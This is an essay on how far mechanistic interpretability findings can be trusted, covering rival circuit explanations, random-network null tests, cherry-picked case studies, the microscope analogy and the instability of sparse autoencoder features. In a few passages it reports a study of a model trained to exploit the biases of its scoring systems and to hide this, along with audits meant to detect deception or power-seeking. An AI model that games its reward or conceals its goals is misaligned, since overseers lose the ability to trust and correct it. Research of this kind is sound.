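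The researchers first ran each possible part of the network on its own and found 85 parts, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates that matched the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, picking two algorithms for computing XOR and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps. A group counted as a match if it passed an interchange test, in which they replaced its state with its state on another input and checked that the output changed exactly as the algorithm implied. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so by this test the network used both.

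The networks' small size doesn't seem to be the cause, since making them bigger made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. The true numbers are higher, because the team only tried circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

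Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the improvement levelled off after four gates. This gives some hope for language models, which do many tasks with the same neurons. A search of the last few layers of a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, found 3,209 valid circuits. However, those layers were only three neurons wide, so this is weak evidence about language models. Researchers have also proposed rival accounts of how small networks do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock.

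Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because in these experiments simplicity was not enough to single one out. Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that several explanations remain. It can matter which circuit the network uses, because two circuits that agree on the inputs tested so far may disagree on a new one. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, by contrast, describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists accept both.

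### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content. It tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests will produce about 500 false alarms.

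*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), also led by Méloux, applies this lesson to neural networks. Its equivalent of the dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If a method still finds an explanation in such a network, the explanation is weak evidence of learning. Many methods fail this check, including sparse autoencoders, which find interpretable-looking features in random networks.

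Méloux and his co-authors propose to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the estimated effect of a drug. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what form it may take (a circuit, say, or a probe), and how to score wrong answers. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer e gives to q)

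where D measures how far apart the two answers are. If even the best explanation has a large error, the chosen form does not suit the network. If several share the lowest error, the researchers should report all of them instead of picking one.

They would also compare each result with a null, meaning what the same method finds when there is nothing relevant to find. To do this, they repeat the analysis on B randomised copies of the network and compute

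p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The team tried this on probes trained to tell favourable film reviews from hostile ones using BERT's activations on 1,000 sentences. They did the same for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the real BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer.

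This is possible because a network with random weights still produces different activations for different words. "Terrible" and "wonderful" look different to a probe, so it can learn which patterns go with bad reviews. The information is a by-product of feeding words into a network, which makes it quite a good example of a spandrel. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, but this experiment gives no good evidence that it did.

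The other two experiments were less discouraging. When probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, BERT's middle layers beat the random copies, though by much less than they beat a simple baseline. The third experiment trained probes on a small language model called Pythia to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The numbers the model assigns to words before its first layer already explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers on top of them reduced this to about 38% by the end. The trained layers preserved slightly more than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the last layers. So the model's layers did learn some geography, but most of what the probes found was already present before the first layer.

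Comparing networks with random copies seems to me hard to argue against as a minimum, since it takes little compute and catches real mistakes. But, as Méloux and his co-authors admit, it is a weak test. It can only rule out the possibility that training had nothing to do with the result. The XOR network had learned its task, and it still had tens of thousands of explanations.

The proposal also lets researchers choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, as long as they declare the choice. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. This exemption covers much of the work in the biological case studies, until someone claims that a mechanism is real.

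### A story that the evidence overturned

The rhyming-poem study is a good counterexample to the charge that interpretability researchers only find what they expect. Lindsey's team expected the model to improvise. In that case, features for the rhyme and the meaning should have combined at the end of the second line to produce "rabbit". Instead, the team found "rabbit" features at the line break, before the second line began.

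An account that can be shown wrong in this way is not a just-so story, but the new account, that the model plans ahead, needed its own tests. If the model planned its last word at the line break, changing the plan there should affect that word more than changing it elsewhere. The team suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature at each token in turn. The last word was affected only when they made these changes at the line break.

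If the model plans, the intended word should also shape the words before it. The team traced why the model wrote "like" in the middle of the line and found that the "rabbit" features had promoted a comparison. Suppressing those features changed the middle of the line to suit "habit" instead.

The team then added "rabbit" or "green" to 25 randomly sampled poems, and reported that the model ended its line with the new word in 70% of cases. The scoring may have been a bit generous, since one of the successes they show for "rabbit" ends in "hare". The insertions are also weaker evidence than the suppressions, because they show that the model can write towards a word somebody else inserted, whereas suppressing features that the model activated by itself tells us about what it was already doing.

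The team's rule of choosing labels and groups before any intervention also protects against just-so stories. Without it, a researcher who suppressed a "Texas" group and got an unexpected result could relabel the group to fit.

### What an intervention can confirm

Some of the team's interventions automatically agree with their graphs because of how the team changes a feature. Each feature in the replacement model can write to many later layers, so the team changes its output across a range of layers, and the change cannot affect the original model's neurons until the end of that range.

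Suppose a feature has strength 4 and its link to a second feature has weight 0.5. It contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the second feature's input. If the researchers flip its strength to −4, it contributes −2, so the second feature's input falls by 4. If the second feature lies inside the range, this drop follows from the graph's arithmetic, so the experiment could not have come out differently.

The prediction can fail beyond the range because mechanisms the graph missed may swamp the effect, or because a chain of several steps may exist in the replacement model but not in the original. Even effects on the model's output, which Lindsey's team trust most, are incomplete evidence. The team also keep attention patterns fixed during interventions, so the experiment leaves out any effect that works by changing where the model attends.

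Ameisen and colleagues call their own validation "very coarse". They usually change several features at once and check the direction of the effect, not its exact size. They also typically try different layers and use the one with the largest effect. This is a small version of the salmon problem, because the largest of many results will tend to look more impressive than a typical one.

The researchers also ran broader checks. Across pairs of features, the influence that the graphs implied had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. But the differences grew considerably over further layers. So a graph is probably a decent guide to the model's next step, but a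 worse guide to long chains of steps.

### Tests that separate a mechanism from a story

The best test depends on which rival explanation a researcher wants to rule out:

- If the pattern may belong to the text they searched, they can check the label on a different collection, or on every possible case, as with addition.
- If the method may find patterns in anything, they can run it on randomised copies of the network.
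- If an intervention may have opened an unusual route, they can repeat it at normal strength and check that the component varies on ordinary inputs.
- If another mechanism fits as well, they need an intervention for which the two mechanisms predict different results.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the last of these with a tiny network. It copies one input, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. The network still works if you remove either neuron and keep the other, so A alone looks like the mechanism, and so does B alone. Collecting more inputs does not help, and neither does preferring the smaller circuit, since both contain one neuron.

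We can settle this by setting the input to 0 and forcing one neuron at a time to 1. When A is forced to 1, the network outputs 1, but someone who thought that only B mattered would have predicted 0. Forcing B to 1 refutes the opposite view in the same way, which leaves only the explanation that includes both neurons. In a large network, it is much harder to know which interventions will distinguish between the competing explanations.

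*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proposes a more systematic way to look for such cases, using two interventions. Noising damages one component in a normal run, and denoising repairs one component in a damaged run. If either of two components is enough, damaging one leaves the output unchanged, while repairing one restores it. If the network needs both, damaging one breaks the output, and repairing one does not fix it. If each adds its own share, both interventions have a partial effect. A researcher who used only noising would miss the spare component in the first case.

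It also helps to try a test on networks whose mechanism is already known. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested six published circuits on whether they preserve the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to them, and whether they contain anything unnecessary. The circuits built into a model by hand came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

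Ameisen's team describe the more demanding goal of accurately predicting how changing any feature at any layer will affect any other feature. A first step for the rhyming poem would be to write down beforehand how much suppressing "rabbit" should lower the chance of that word, and then test the prediction on poems that somebody else picked.

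## Cherry-picked cases and the charge of stamp-collecting

If the account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes is true in every detail, a critic could still make two complaints. The first is that the researchers cherry-picked, showing the poems in which they found a plan when the model may write others differently. The second is that the work is stamp-collecting. Even if the model wrote every poem the same way, this would be one more fact about a single model, and such facts may never add up to general knowledge.

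Better sampling fixes cherry-picking, but it doesn't answer the charge of stamp-collecting, because researchers can collect a representative set of cases without developing a theory that explains them.

### What a single case can prove

Lindsey and colleagues say they took their published examples from the quarter or so of prompts on which their tools had worked, and they call the result "a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". They defend the examples as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in some contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere, but say they cannot guarantee it.

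In mathematics, the simplest way to prove that something exists is to give an example. Pointing to 2 proves that a prime number can be even, no matter how many other numbers you passed over to find it. But this doesn't show how common even primes are, and in fact 2 is the only one.

The rhyme study refutes the view that language models, because they produce one token at a time, never settle on a later word in advance. It also gives other researchers a reason to look for planning. It does not show that Claude usually plans its rhymes, or that other models do. Lindsey's team write in their introduction that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" uses several intermediate reasoning steps internally, but a set of chosen cases cannot establish how often it does so.

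Selection can also undermine the existence proof. Unlike the claim that 2 is prime, an interpretation of a network can easily be wrong, and a researcher who searches hundreds of prompts for the most striking one will sometimes pick a fluke. Researchers can guard against this by testing the case again after choosing it. Lindsey's team say they tried to run their validation experiments only after identifying the cases of interest, so lucky results should not have affected which cases they published.

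### How common the mechanism could be

Suppose researchers draw prompts at random and manage to read what the model is doing in a share s of them. Among the prompts they can read, a share r show a particular mechanism. So at least s × r of all prompts use it. The unread prompts, a share of 1 − s, might all use the mechanism or might never use it. If the readings are right, the true frequency f therefore satisfies

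s × r ≤ f ≤ s × r + (1 − s)

With s = 0.25 and r = 1, the mechanism occurs in between 25% and 100% of prompts. With r = 0.5, the range is 12.5% to 87.5%. Both ranges are 75 percentage points wide, because the width depends only on s. Studying 10,000 prompts instead of 100 with the same tool will not narrow the range.

The formula also applies to safety audits. If an auditor reads a quarter of the prompts and finds no sign of deception, then r = 0, and deception could still occur in up to 75% of prompts. Lindsey's team similarly write that failing to find a problem with their present methods would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

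The published case studies do not support even this range. The quarter refers to prompts that the team chose to try, which may differ from what people usually ask Claude. For most mechanisms, the team also did not report what share of the readable prompts showed the mechanism, so we know only that its frequency is above zero. For the poems, the team did report a share. They found plans in half and may have missed plans in the other half, so the model planned in somewhere between half and all of them.

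Lindsey's team did count cases in one study. Marks and colleagues had trained a model to exploit the biases of the systems that scored its answers, and to keep quiet about it. Lindsey's team found a feature for those biases and checked it on 100 short exchanges between a human and an assistant. It was active in all 100, but in only one when the team presented the same questions without the dialogue format. The test gave a result for every prompt, since a feature is either active or not. However, an active feature may contribute little to the answer. When the model recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup, other pathways contributed more.

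### Sampling that narrows the range

Researchers can start by defining the population they care about and drawing cases from it before examining any. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with the mistakes small open models make on standard benchmarks. It used every failure on a coding benchmark and a random sample from the other three. Its method traces why a model preferred a wrong token to a better one, so each failure must have an identifiable token where the answer went wrong and a replacement that would have corrected it.

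Only 17% of failures on GAIA2, a benchmark of long tasks, met their conditions, as did 41% on a mathematics benchmark. These are upper limits on s, because meeting the conditions makes a failure usable but doesn't explain it, and the team found the traces informative only in some cases. A claim about what causes the GAIA2 failures would therefore have a range at least 83 percentage points wide. These percentages look no better than Lindsey's quarter, but they are more useful because it is clear what they are percentages of.

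Another way to narrow the range is to use a simpler method that gives an answer for nearly every case. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that the evidence for planned rhymes rests on a few persuasive examples from one closed model. They looked for planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, using 1,050 opening lines. To steer a model from rhyming with "sick" to rhyming with "pain", for example, they took the average activation at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They then added 1.5 times the difference to the activation at the end of a new opening line.

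All but the models worst at rhyming then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the right one. This alone doesn't prove planning, because steering may only have changed which sound the model matches when it reaches the last word. So the team deleted the last word of the second line and had the same model fill the gap without the first line in its input. Every model picked a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering, the models picked the new rhyme at a similar rate, so they had apparently written the middle of the line to suit its ending.

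Maar's team chose the layer and position where steering worked best for each model, and they used only ten groups of rhymes. Still, their study is much better evidence that planning is common than any number of hand-picked poems. It also shows which parts of the original case are typical and which are peculiar. Lindsey's team had found Claude's plan at the line break, but steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, while all the models responded to steering at the last word of the first line.

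Samples are small partly because annotating an attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group the features instead, for about five cents per graph. They wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with an American state as the intermediate step and half with a country, and tested them on a small open model, Gemma-2-2B. The automatic grouping included the intermediate step in 97 cases. The researchers checked the other three graphs themselves and found the step in two.

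If the labels are right, the model represented the intermediate step in 99% to 100% of these questions. That estimate is precise, but it applies only to a very narrow set of questions. The labels may also be worse on other questions, since on arithmetic they were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier researchers had found.

Finding the intermediate step is also easier than controlling the answer with it. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) intervened on questions of the same form for 2,450 pairs of American entities. The hit rate was 24.1% when they intervened on the state features alone and 43.6% when they intervened on the state and capital features together. They warn that their case studies show the extremes, and refer readers to the full tables for general claims.

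Some prompts will remain unreadable. Survey researchers have a similar problem with people who do not answer, and one solution is to pick some of them at random and try much harder to reach them. Suppose that 25 out of 100 random prompts are readable and all 25 show the mechanism. If researchers pick 15 of the other 75 at random, spend a few extra days on each, and find the mechanism in 3, the best estimate for the whole sample is

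25 + 75 × (3/15) = 40

An estimate based on 15 prompts is rough, but it is a lot more useful than a range of 25 to 100.

Automation makes cherry-picking easier too. Patel's team ran their method on 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting the resulting graphs were, read the top ten and found two worth showing. In one, the model continued a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the sentence never mentioned water. This is a reasonable way to look for hypotheses, and because the team reported the numbers, readers can see that the two graphs aren't typical.

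### The remark attributed to Rutherford

People who dismiss descriptive science often quote the physicist Ernest Rutherford: "All science is either physics or stamp collecting." There is no direct evidence that he said this. Quote Investigator's *Quote Origin* (2015) did not find the remark in any of Rutherford's writings or interviews. The earliest version it found is a paraphrase in the physicist John Desmond Bernal's book *The Social Function of Science*, published in January 1939, after Rutherford's death. Bernal wrote that Rutherford "used to divide science into physics and stamp collecting".

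A New Zealand journal printed the usual wording in 1952 and credited it to an unnamed person overheard after one of Rutherford's lectures. Todayinsci, a website that collects science quotations, traces it to a 1962 book about Rutherford's time in Manchester, which gives no source.

Bernal had worked in Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, so he may well have heard something like it. But he was writing about the pleasure scientists take in their work. He added that carrying the analogy through would reduce science to "gadgeteering" and stamp collecting, which would make physicists hobbyists too.

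A stamp collector can describe every stamp in a collection correctly and still not know what the next one will look like. Similarly, someone who knows how Claude finds the capital of Texas and how it plans a rhyme may not be able to predict how it will answer a medical question. According to *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), most work in mechanistic interpretability is "fundamentally descriptive", and most circuit analysis covers a single model, often at a single stage of its training.

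### Cells and spectral lines

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn (2024) reply that young sciences often start this way. People discovered cells long before anyone counted white blood cells to study cancer, and they discovered spectral lines (the particular colours of light that each element emits or absorbs) long before Bohr used them to explain the atom.

Olah and Jermyn also explain why description should come first. In a mature field there are only a few serious hypotheses, so one well-chosen measurement can be enough to choose between them. In a young field, nobody may have thought of the right one yet. A physicist in the 1800s who listed every source of the Sun's energy they could think of would have missed nuclear reactions. Numbers can also mislead when nobody is sure what they measure. Olah and Jermyn's own team once tried a new way of training sparse autoencoders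 that looked promising on summary statistics until they inspected the features.

They answer the charge of cherry-picking with what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that it cannot be noise or an artefact of the instrument. When Robert Hooke drew the cells he saw under his microscope, it did not matter whether he had also looked at hundreds of dull specimens and left them out. This is the same argument as the existence proof, but it also explains why nobody needed statistics to be convinced.

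Olah and Jermyn add the condition that the structure must not come from somewhere other than the model. Some methods for highlighting the parts of a photograph that influenced a classifier produce impressive pictures but mostly reproduce the photograph. The curve detectors meet this condition easily because the pattern is in the weights themselves. The diagram of the Dallas example is a harder case because some of its tidiness comes from the researchers' own grouping and labelling, so the evidence for it depends more on the interventions.

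The physicist Chad Orzel also defends the stamp collectors. He thinks they have to gather a huge amount of information before anyone can see the patterns in it. His main example is Darwin, who spent years studying organisms in great detail.

The history fits the argument less neatly than Olah and Jermyn suggest. Hooke published his drawing in 1665, and Schwann did not propose his cell theory until 1839. Nor did spectral lines have to wait for Bohr to become quantitative. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, used precise measurements of hydrogen's visible lines to find a formula for their wavelengths:

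λ = 364.6 nm × m² / (m² − 4)

Setting m = 3 in Balmer's formula gives 656.3 nanometres, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line, and m = 4 gives 486.1, the blue-green one. Bohr explained the formula in 1913. The spectral data that helped produce atomic theory were exact measurements of one quantity, which anyone could compare from line to line. Interpretability researchers mostly lack measurements like these so far, since one team's features, another's lens directions and a third's steering vectors are hard to compare.

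### A catalogue that led nowhere

Olah and Jermyn's examples are themselves chosen from the successes. They prove that description can lead to theory, but not that it usually does.

A less encouraging example is the psychology of Edward Titchener, who trained observers at Cornell to break their experiences down into elementary sensations. His *An Outline of Psychology* (1896) listed more than 44,000 of them, mostly visual. The list looks a bit like a dictionary of features. No lasting theory came of it, and the school barely survived his death in 1927. Psychologists in Würzburg reported thoughts without images or sensations, Titchener's observers did not, and there was no independent way to find out who was right. Some of the list's structure may have come from the observers' training, which would violate Olah and Jermyn's condition.

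Interpretability researchers are in a better position, because two laboratories that disagree about an open model can run the same intervention on it. But sparse autoencoders also find features in random networks, which gives researchers a similar reason to worry about where their catalogue comes from. As far as I know, nobody has counted how many descriptive programmes ended like Titchener's and how many like Hooke's, so we can't estimate the odds from history.

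### What it takes for cases to add up

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes research that characterises an individual case from research that seeks general claims. He thinks interpretability research mostly seeks general claims but lacks principles for deciding which other models a finding should apply to. Randomly sampling prompts does not help with this, because the prompts may all be run on the same model.

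It is not obvious what it means for two models to have the same circuit. Trott suggests that parts of different models could correspond by doing the same job, sitting at a similar depth, appearing at the same point in training, connecting to other parts in the same way, or occupying a similar region among the weights. Planned rhymes seem to match across models more closely in the job they do than in where the model stores them.

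He tested two of these on a very simple component, an attention head that looks mainly at the token just before the current one. He used nine copies of each of four small Pythia models, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. For each head he computed

R = average over tokens i of A(i, i − 1)

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the head gives from token i to the previous token. In all four sizes, heads with a high score appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens of text. A curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest score. The larger models tended to develop such heads somewhat earlier. Their position in the network varied much more.

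This is more than stamp-collecting, because the copies Trott examined can be used to predict fairly well when such a head will appear in another copy. But the models were small and closely related. Trott also measured only which tokens the heads attend to, and that does not establish what the heads do for the model.

Generality across models matters less to someone who cares about only one model. A company checking whether its own chatbot hides its goals can ignore the charge of stamp-collecting, because the finding doesn't have to apply to other chatbots. Cherry-picking is still a concern, because the finding must hold for prompts that nobody has read.

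## The microscope analogy and what scientific instruments show

Much of what researchers have reported about Claude's inner steps came through tools they trained themselves, which they often compare to microscopes. The comparison has a useful history, because people have argued for four centuries about when to believe what they see through an instrument. But researchers use the comparison for at least three different purposes.

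### Three instruments under one name

In the analogy, the microscope is usually a tool for looking inside a network. Lindsey and colleagues want one that lets them look "with as few assumptions as possible". They used a transcoder, which is closely related to the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE learns to reconstruct its own input, whereas a transcoder learns to reproduce the output of a layer of neurons from that layer's input. Researchers can therefore substitute it for the neurons, as Lindsey and colleagues did in the replacement model.

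Sometimes the network is the microscope, and its training data is the specimen. A model that predicts data well must have picked up some of the data's structure, so studying the model may teach people about the data. Olah wrote about this idea in 2015, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reviews attempts to apply it to models of proteins and DNA. For example, one SAE feature in a protein model responded to the Nudix box, a sequence pattern found in certain enzymes. It also responded strongly to a protein that the Swiss-Prot database did not list as having one. The researchers checked the protein's structure and a second database, and found that Swiss-Prot had missed the Nudix box.

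Another example is less clear. A feature in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, was active on viral genes embedded in bacterial genomes and on the fragments of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. The feature stayed active when researchers scrambled these fragments, but switched off when they scrambled the repeated bacterial sequences around them. Anthropic concludes that the model had learned how viruses relate to bacterial immunity. A simpler explanation, that the feature responds to the repeats, fits the scrambling results at least as well.

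Claims like these are about proteins and DNA, so biologists can check them without trusting the SAE or knowing whether the model uses the feature.

The third instrument is a medical scanner. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for an "MRI for AI", a checkup with a high chance of finding problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat it and scan it again, as doctors do with patients. He bet strongly that interpretability would produce such a checkup within 5 to 10 years, and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

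A scanner has to meet a higher standard than a microscope, because people will act on its negative results. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden problem, and a scanner finds 25% of them and never raises a false alarm. It clears 975 models, and 75 of them have the problem. A clean scan therefore lowers the risk only from 10% to 7.7%. If the scanner found 99% of the problems, it would clear 901 models, and only one of those would have the problem.

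Developers need to test their scanner on models whose problems they already know to learn which kind of scanner they have. Amodei describes a small trial in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. One model is not enough to estimate a detection rate, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training.

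### Lenses, moons and mesosomes

Robert Hooke thought the cells he drew in cork were empty pores. Cell theory took so long to follow partly because lenses were poor. In the 1820s the zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards reported that animal tissues all consisted of tiny globules of the same size, about 1/300 of a millimetre wide. In 1827 Thomas Hodgkin and Joseph Jackson Lister looked at similar tissues through better lenses and could not find the globules, which were probably in large part a product of Milne-Edwards's microscope.

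In 1676 Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a draper in Delft, told the Royal Society in London that he had seen tiny animals in water. He was right, but he kept his best methods to himself and others struggled to see the animals. He sent statements from eight witnesses, but his claim gained much more support when Robert Hooke saw the animals through a microscope of his own in 1677.

In 1610 Galileo took his telescope to Bologna to show people the moons of Jupiter, and most of the guests could not make them out. One of them, Martin Horky, wrote to Johannes Kepler that the instrument worked wonderfully on earth but deceived people when pointed at the sky. The objection was reasonable, because anyone could check the telescope's view of a distant building by walking over to it, but nobody could do the same with Jupiter. The doubts faded as Kepler saw the moons and the Jesuit astronomers in Rome found them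 with their own telescopes.

Doubts about what an instrument shows are sometimes justified. From the 1950s, biologists using electron microscopes saw folded pouches in the cell membranes of bacteria. They named them mesosomes and suggested that they helped with cell division or respiration. The biologists had treated the bacteria with chemicals before imaging them. When researchers froze bacteria very quickly instead, the mesosomes mostly disappeared, and by the 1980s most biologists had concluded that the preparation had produced them.

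### Hacking's reasons for trusting an image

The philosopher Ian Hacking asked why biologists believe what they see through a microscope, most fully in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). He thought their confidence comes mainly from practice and does not depend on a theory of how the instrument works, since many of them know little optics.

First, they compare instruments that work in different ways. Red blood platelets contain small dark spots called dense bodies, which show up under an electron microscope. To check whether the microscope had produced the spots, researchers mounted the platelets on a metal grid with labelled squares and looked at the same squares through a fluorescence microscope, which relies on entirely different physics. The spots were in the same places. Hacking argued that this would be an absurd coincidence if the spots were not real.

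Second, biologists intervene on what they see. They can push a fine needle into a cell, inject fluid and watch the cell respond as they expected.

The mesosome case shows how much the first argument depends on the instruments being independent. A hundred electron microscopes would all have shown mesosomes in bacteria that had gone through the same chemical treatment. It can be hard to tell which methods are independent. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that the mesosome dispute was messier than philosophers' accounts of agreement between techniques suggest.

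### The same instrument built twice

Training an SAE starts from random weights, so the easiest check is to train it again from a different random start. If the second dictionary differs from the first, some of what researchers see depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this check in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using two SAEs on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had about 33,000 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

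They compared features by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. An algorithm paired the features of the two SAEs to make the average similarity as high as possible. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees), for both the direction that detects the feature and the one that writes it back into the activations.

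Only 42% of the features were shared. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, two otherwise identical SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight.

The pair had a language model describe each feature, then scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. Shared features scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. So a single SAE probably misses many readable features that another run would have found. The pair conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a network's activations and should not be treated as a list of the features the network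 truly uses.

The amount of disagreement depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. Older SAEs, which use a penalty to keep most features inactive, agreed more than TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features active. Earlier studies had reported over 90% overlap on GPT-2 with smaller SAEs of the older type. Longer training also increased the overlap. Larger dictionaries reduced it, which is a concern because researchers use large dictionaries for the most capable models.

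Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated how likely each feature was to come back in another run:

p = (number of the other 95 runs that contain a similar feature) / 95

The average was about 0.75, but most features came back almost every time or almost never. The team then removed features and measured the damage to the SAE's reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features (p of 0.05 or less) are active less often than stable ones (0.95 or more), so the team removed four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable features still did far less damage on both measures. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words.

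Two runs may also describe the same thing with different axes. Suppose one SAE uses the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (1, 1, 1)/√3. The last direction has a similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each of the other three, so it counts as a new feature although it lies in the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region of the activation space, even though the individual directions differed. But the region's effective dimension was around 60% of the whole space's, compared with 80% for stable features, so finding it again is much less informative than finding a particular feature again.

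A feature's meaning also changes with the size of the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became more specific as the dictionary grew. A biologist who switches to a stronger lens also sees finer parts, but can usually still find the cell that contains them.

### Agreement between different instruments

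Retraining with different starting weights tests whether a result depends on those weights. It cannot detect a bias that every run shares, just as examining more chemically treated bacteria could not show that the mesosome was an artifact of the treatment. All SAEs assume that activations are sums of a few directions, so 96 of them could agree because of that assumption.

A better comparison uses a tool that does not learn a dictionary, such as the Jacobian lens. The lens revealed unspoken intermediate steps, as the attribution graph for the Dallas sentence had. This agreement is encouraging, but the two tools were used on different prompts in different versions of Claude, whereas the grid in Hacking's example was so convincing because both microscopes were used on the same platelets.

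Transcoder features and the averaged activations that Maar's team used both suggest that language models plan rhymes, but the evidence mostly appears at different places in the text. The two instruments were also used on different models, so we can't tell whether the disagreement comes from the instruments or the models.

### Readable features in random networks

To test for something like a mesosome, researchers can look at a specimen that should not contain the structure. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They tried three kinds of random copy:

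- one with every weight redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as in the trained model;
- one that kept the trained model's word representations and randomised the rest;
- the model as it was before its first training step.

They also ran a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word.

For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features based on the text that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether marked words in other passages had activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to guessing. The gap between trained and random networks was larger for small models, and in 2023 Bricken's team could tell a trained one-layer model from a random one using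 similar scores.

The random networks probably produce readable features for the same reason that probes worked on random copies of BERT. The activations still contain information about the input words, so an SAE can find an accurate feature for "Tuesday" that has nothing to do with training. Unlike mesosomes, which were damage to the cells, this feature is a real pattern, but researchers could wrongly attribute it to training.

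The team also looked for a difference that the readability score had missed. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words with

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

where p(w) is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on the word w. A feature that responds to only one word has H = 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has H = 3. In the trained models, H rose in later layers, which suggests that the features became more abstract. In the random networks it generally stayed low. Heap and colleagues take care not to claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Their complaint is about the average readability score, which many researchers had used as evidence that an SAE was working.

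Together with the seed experiments, this suggests that researchers should not trust a feature just because it has a clear label. A clearly labeled feature may vanish in the next run, or may come from a network that never learned anything. Stability across runs does not replace the random-network test, because a feature for a common word could appear in every run and also in a random network.

### What the tool leaves out

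Every instrument misses things. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details closer together than about 0.2 micrometres. Biologists know this limit, so they do not conclude that a sample contains no viruses just because they see none through the microscope.

Transcoders miss a lot of what a model computes. Ameisen and colleagues put their largest transcoder into a small research model and ran it without corrections. The modified model picked the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder with 30 million features had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

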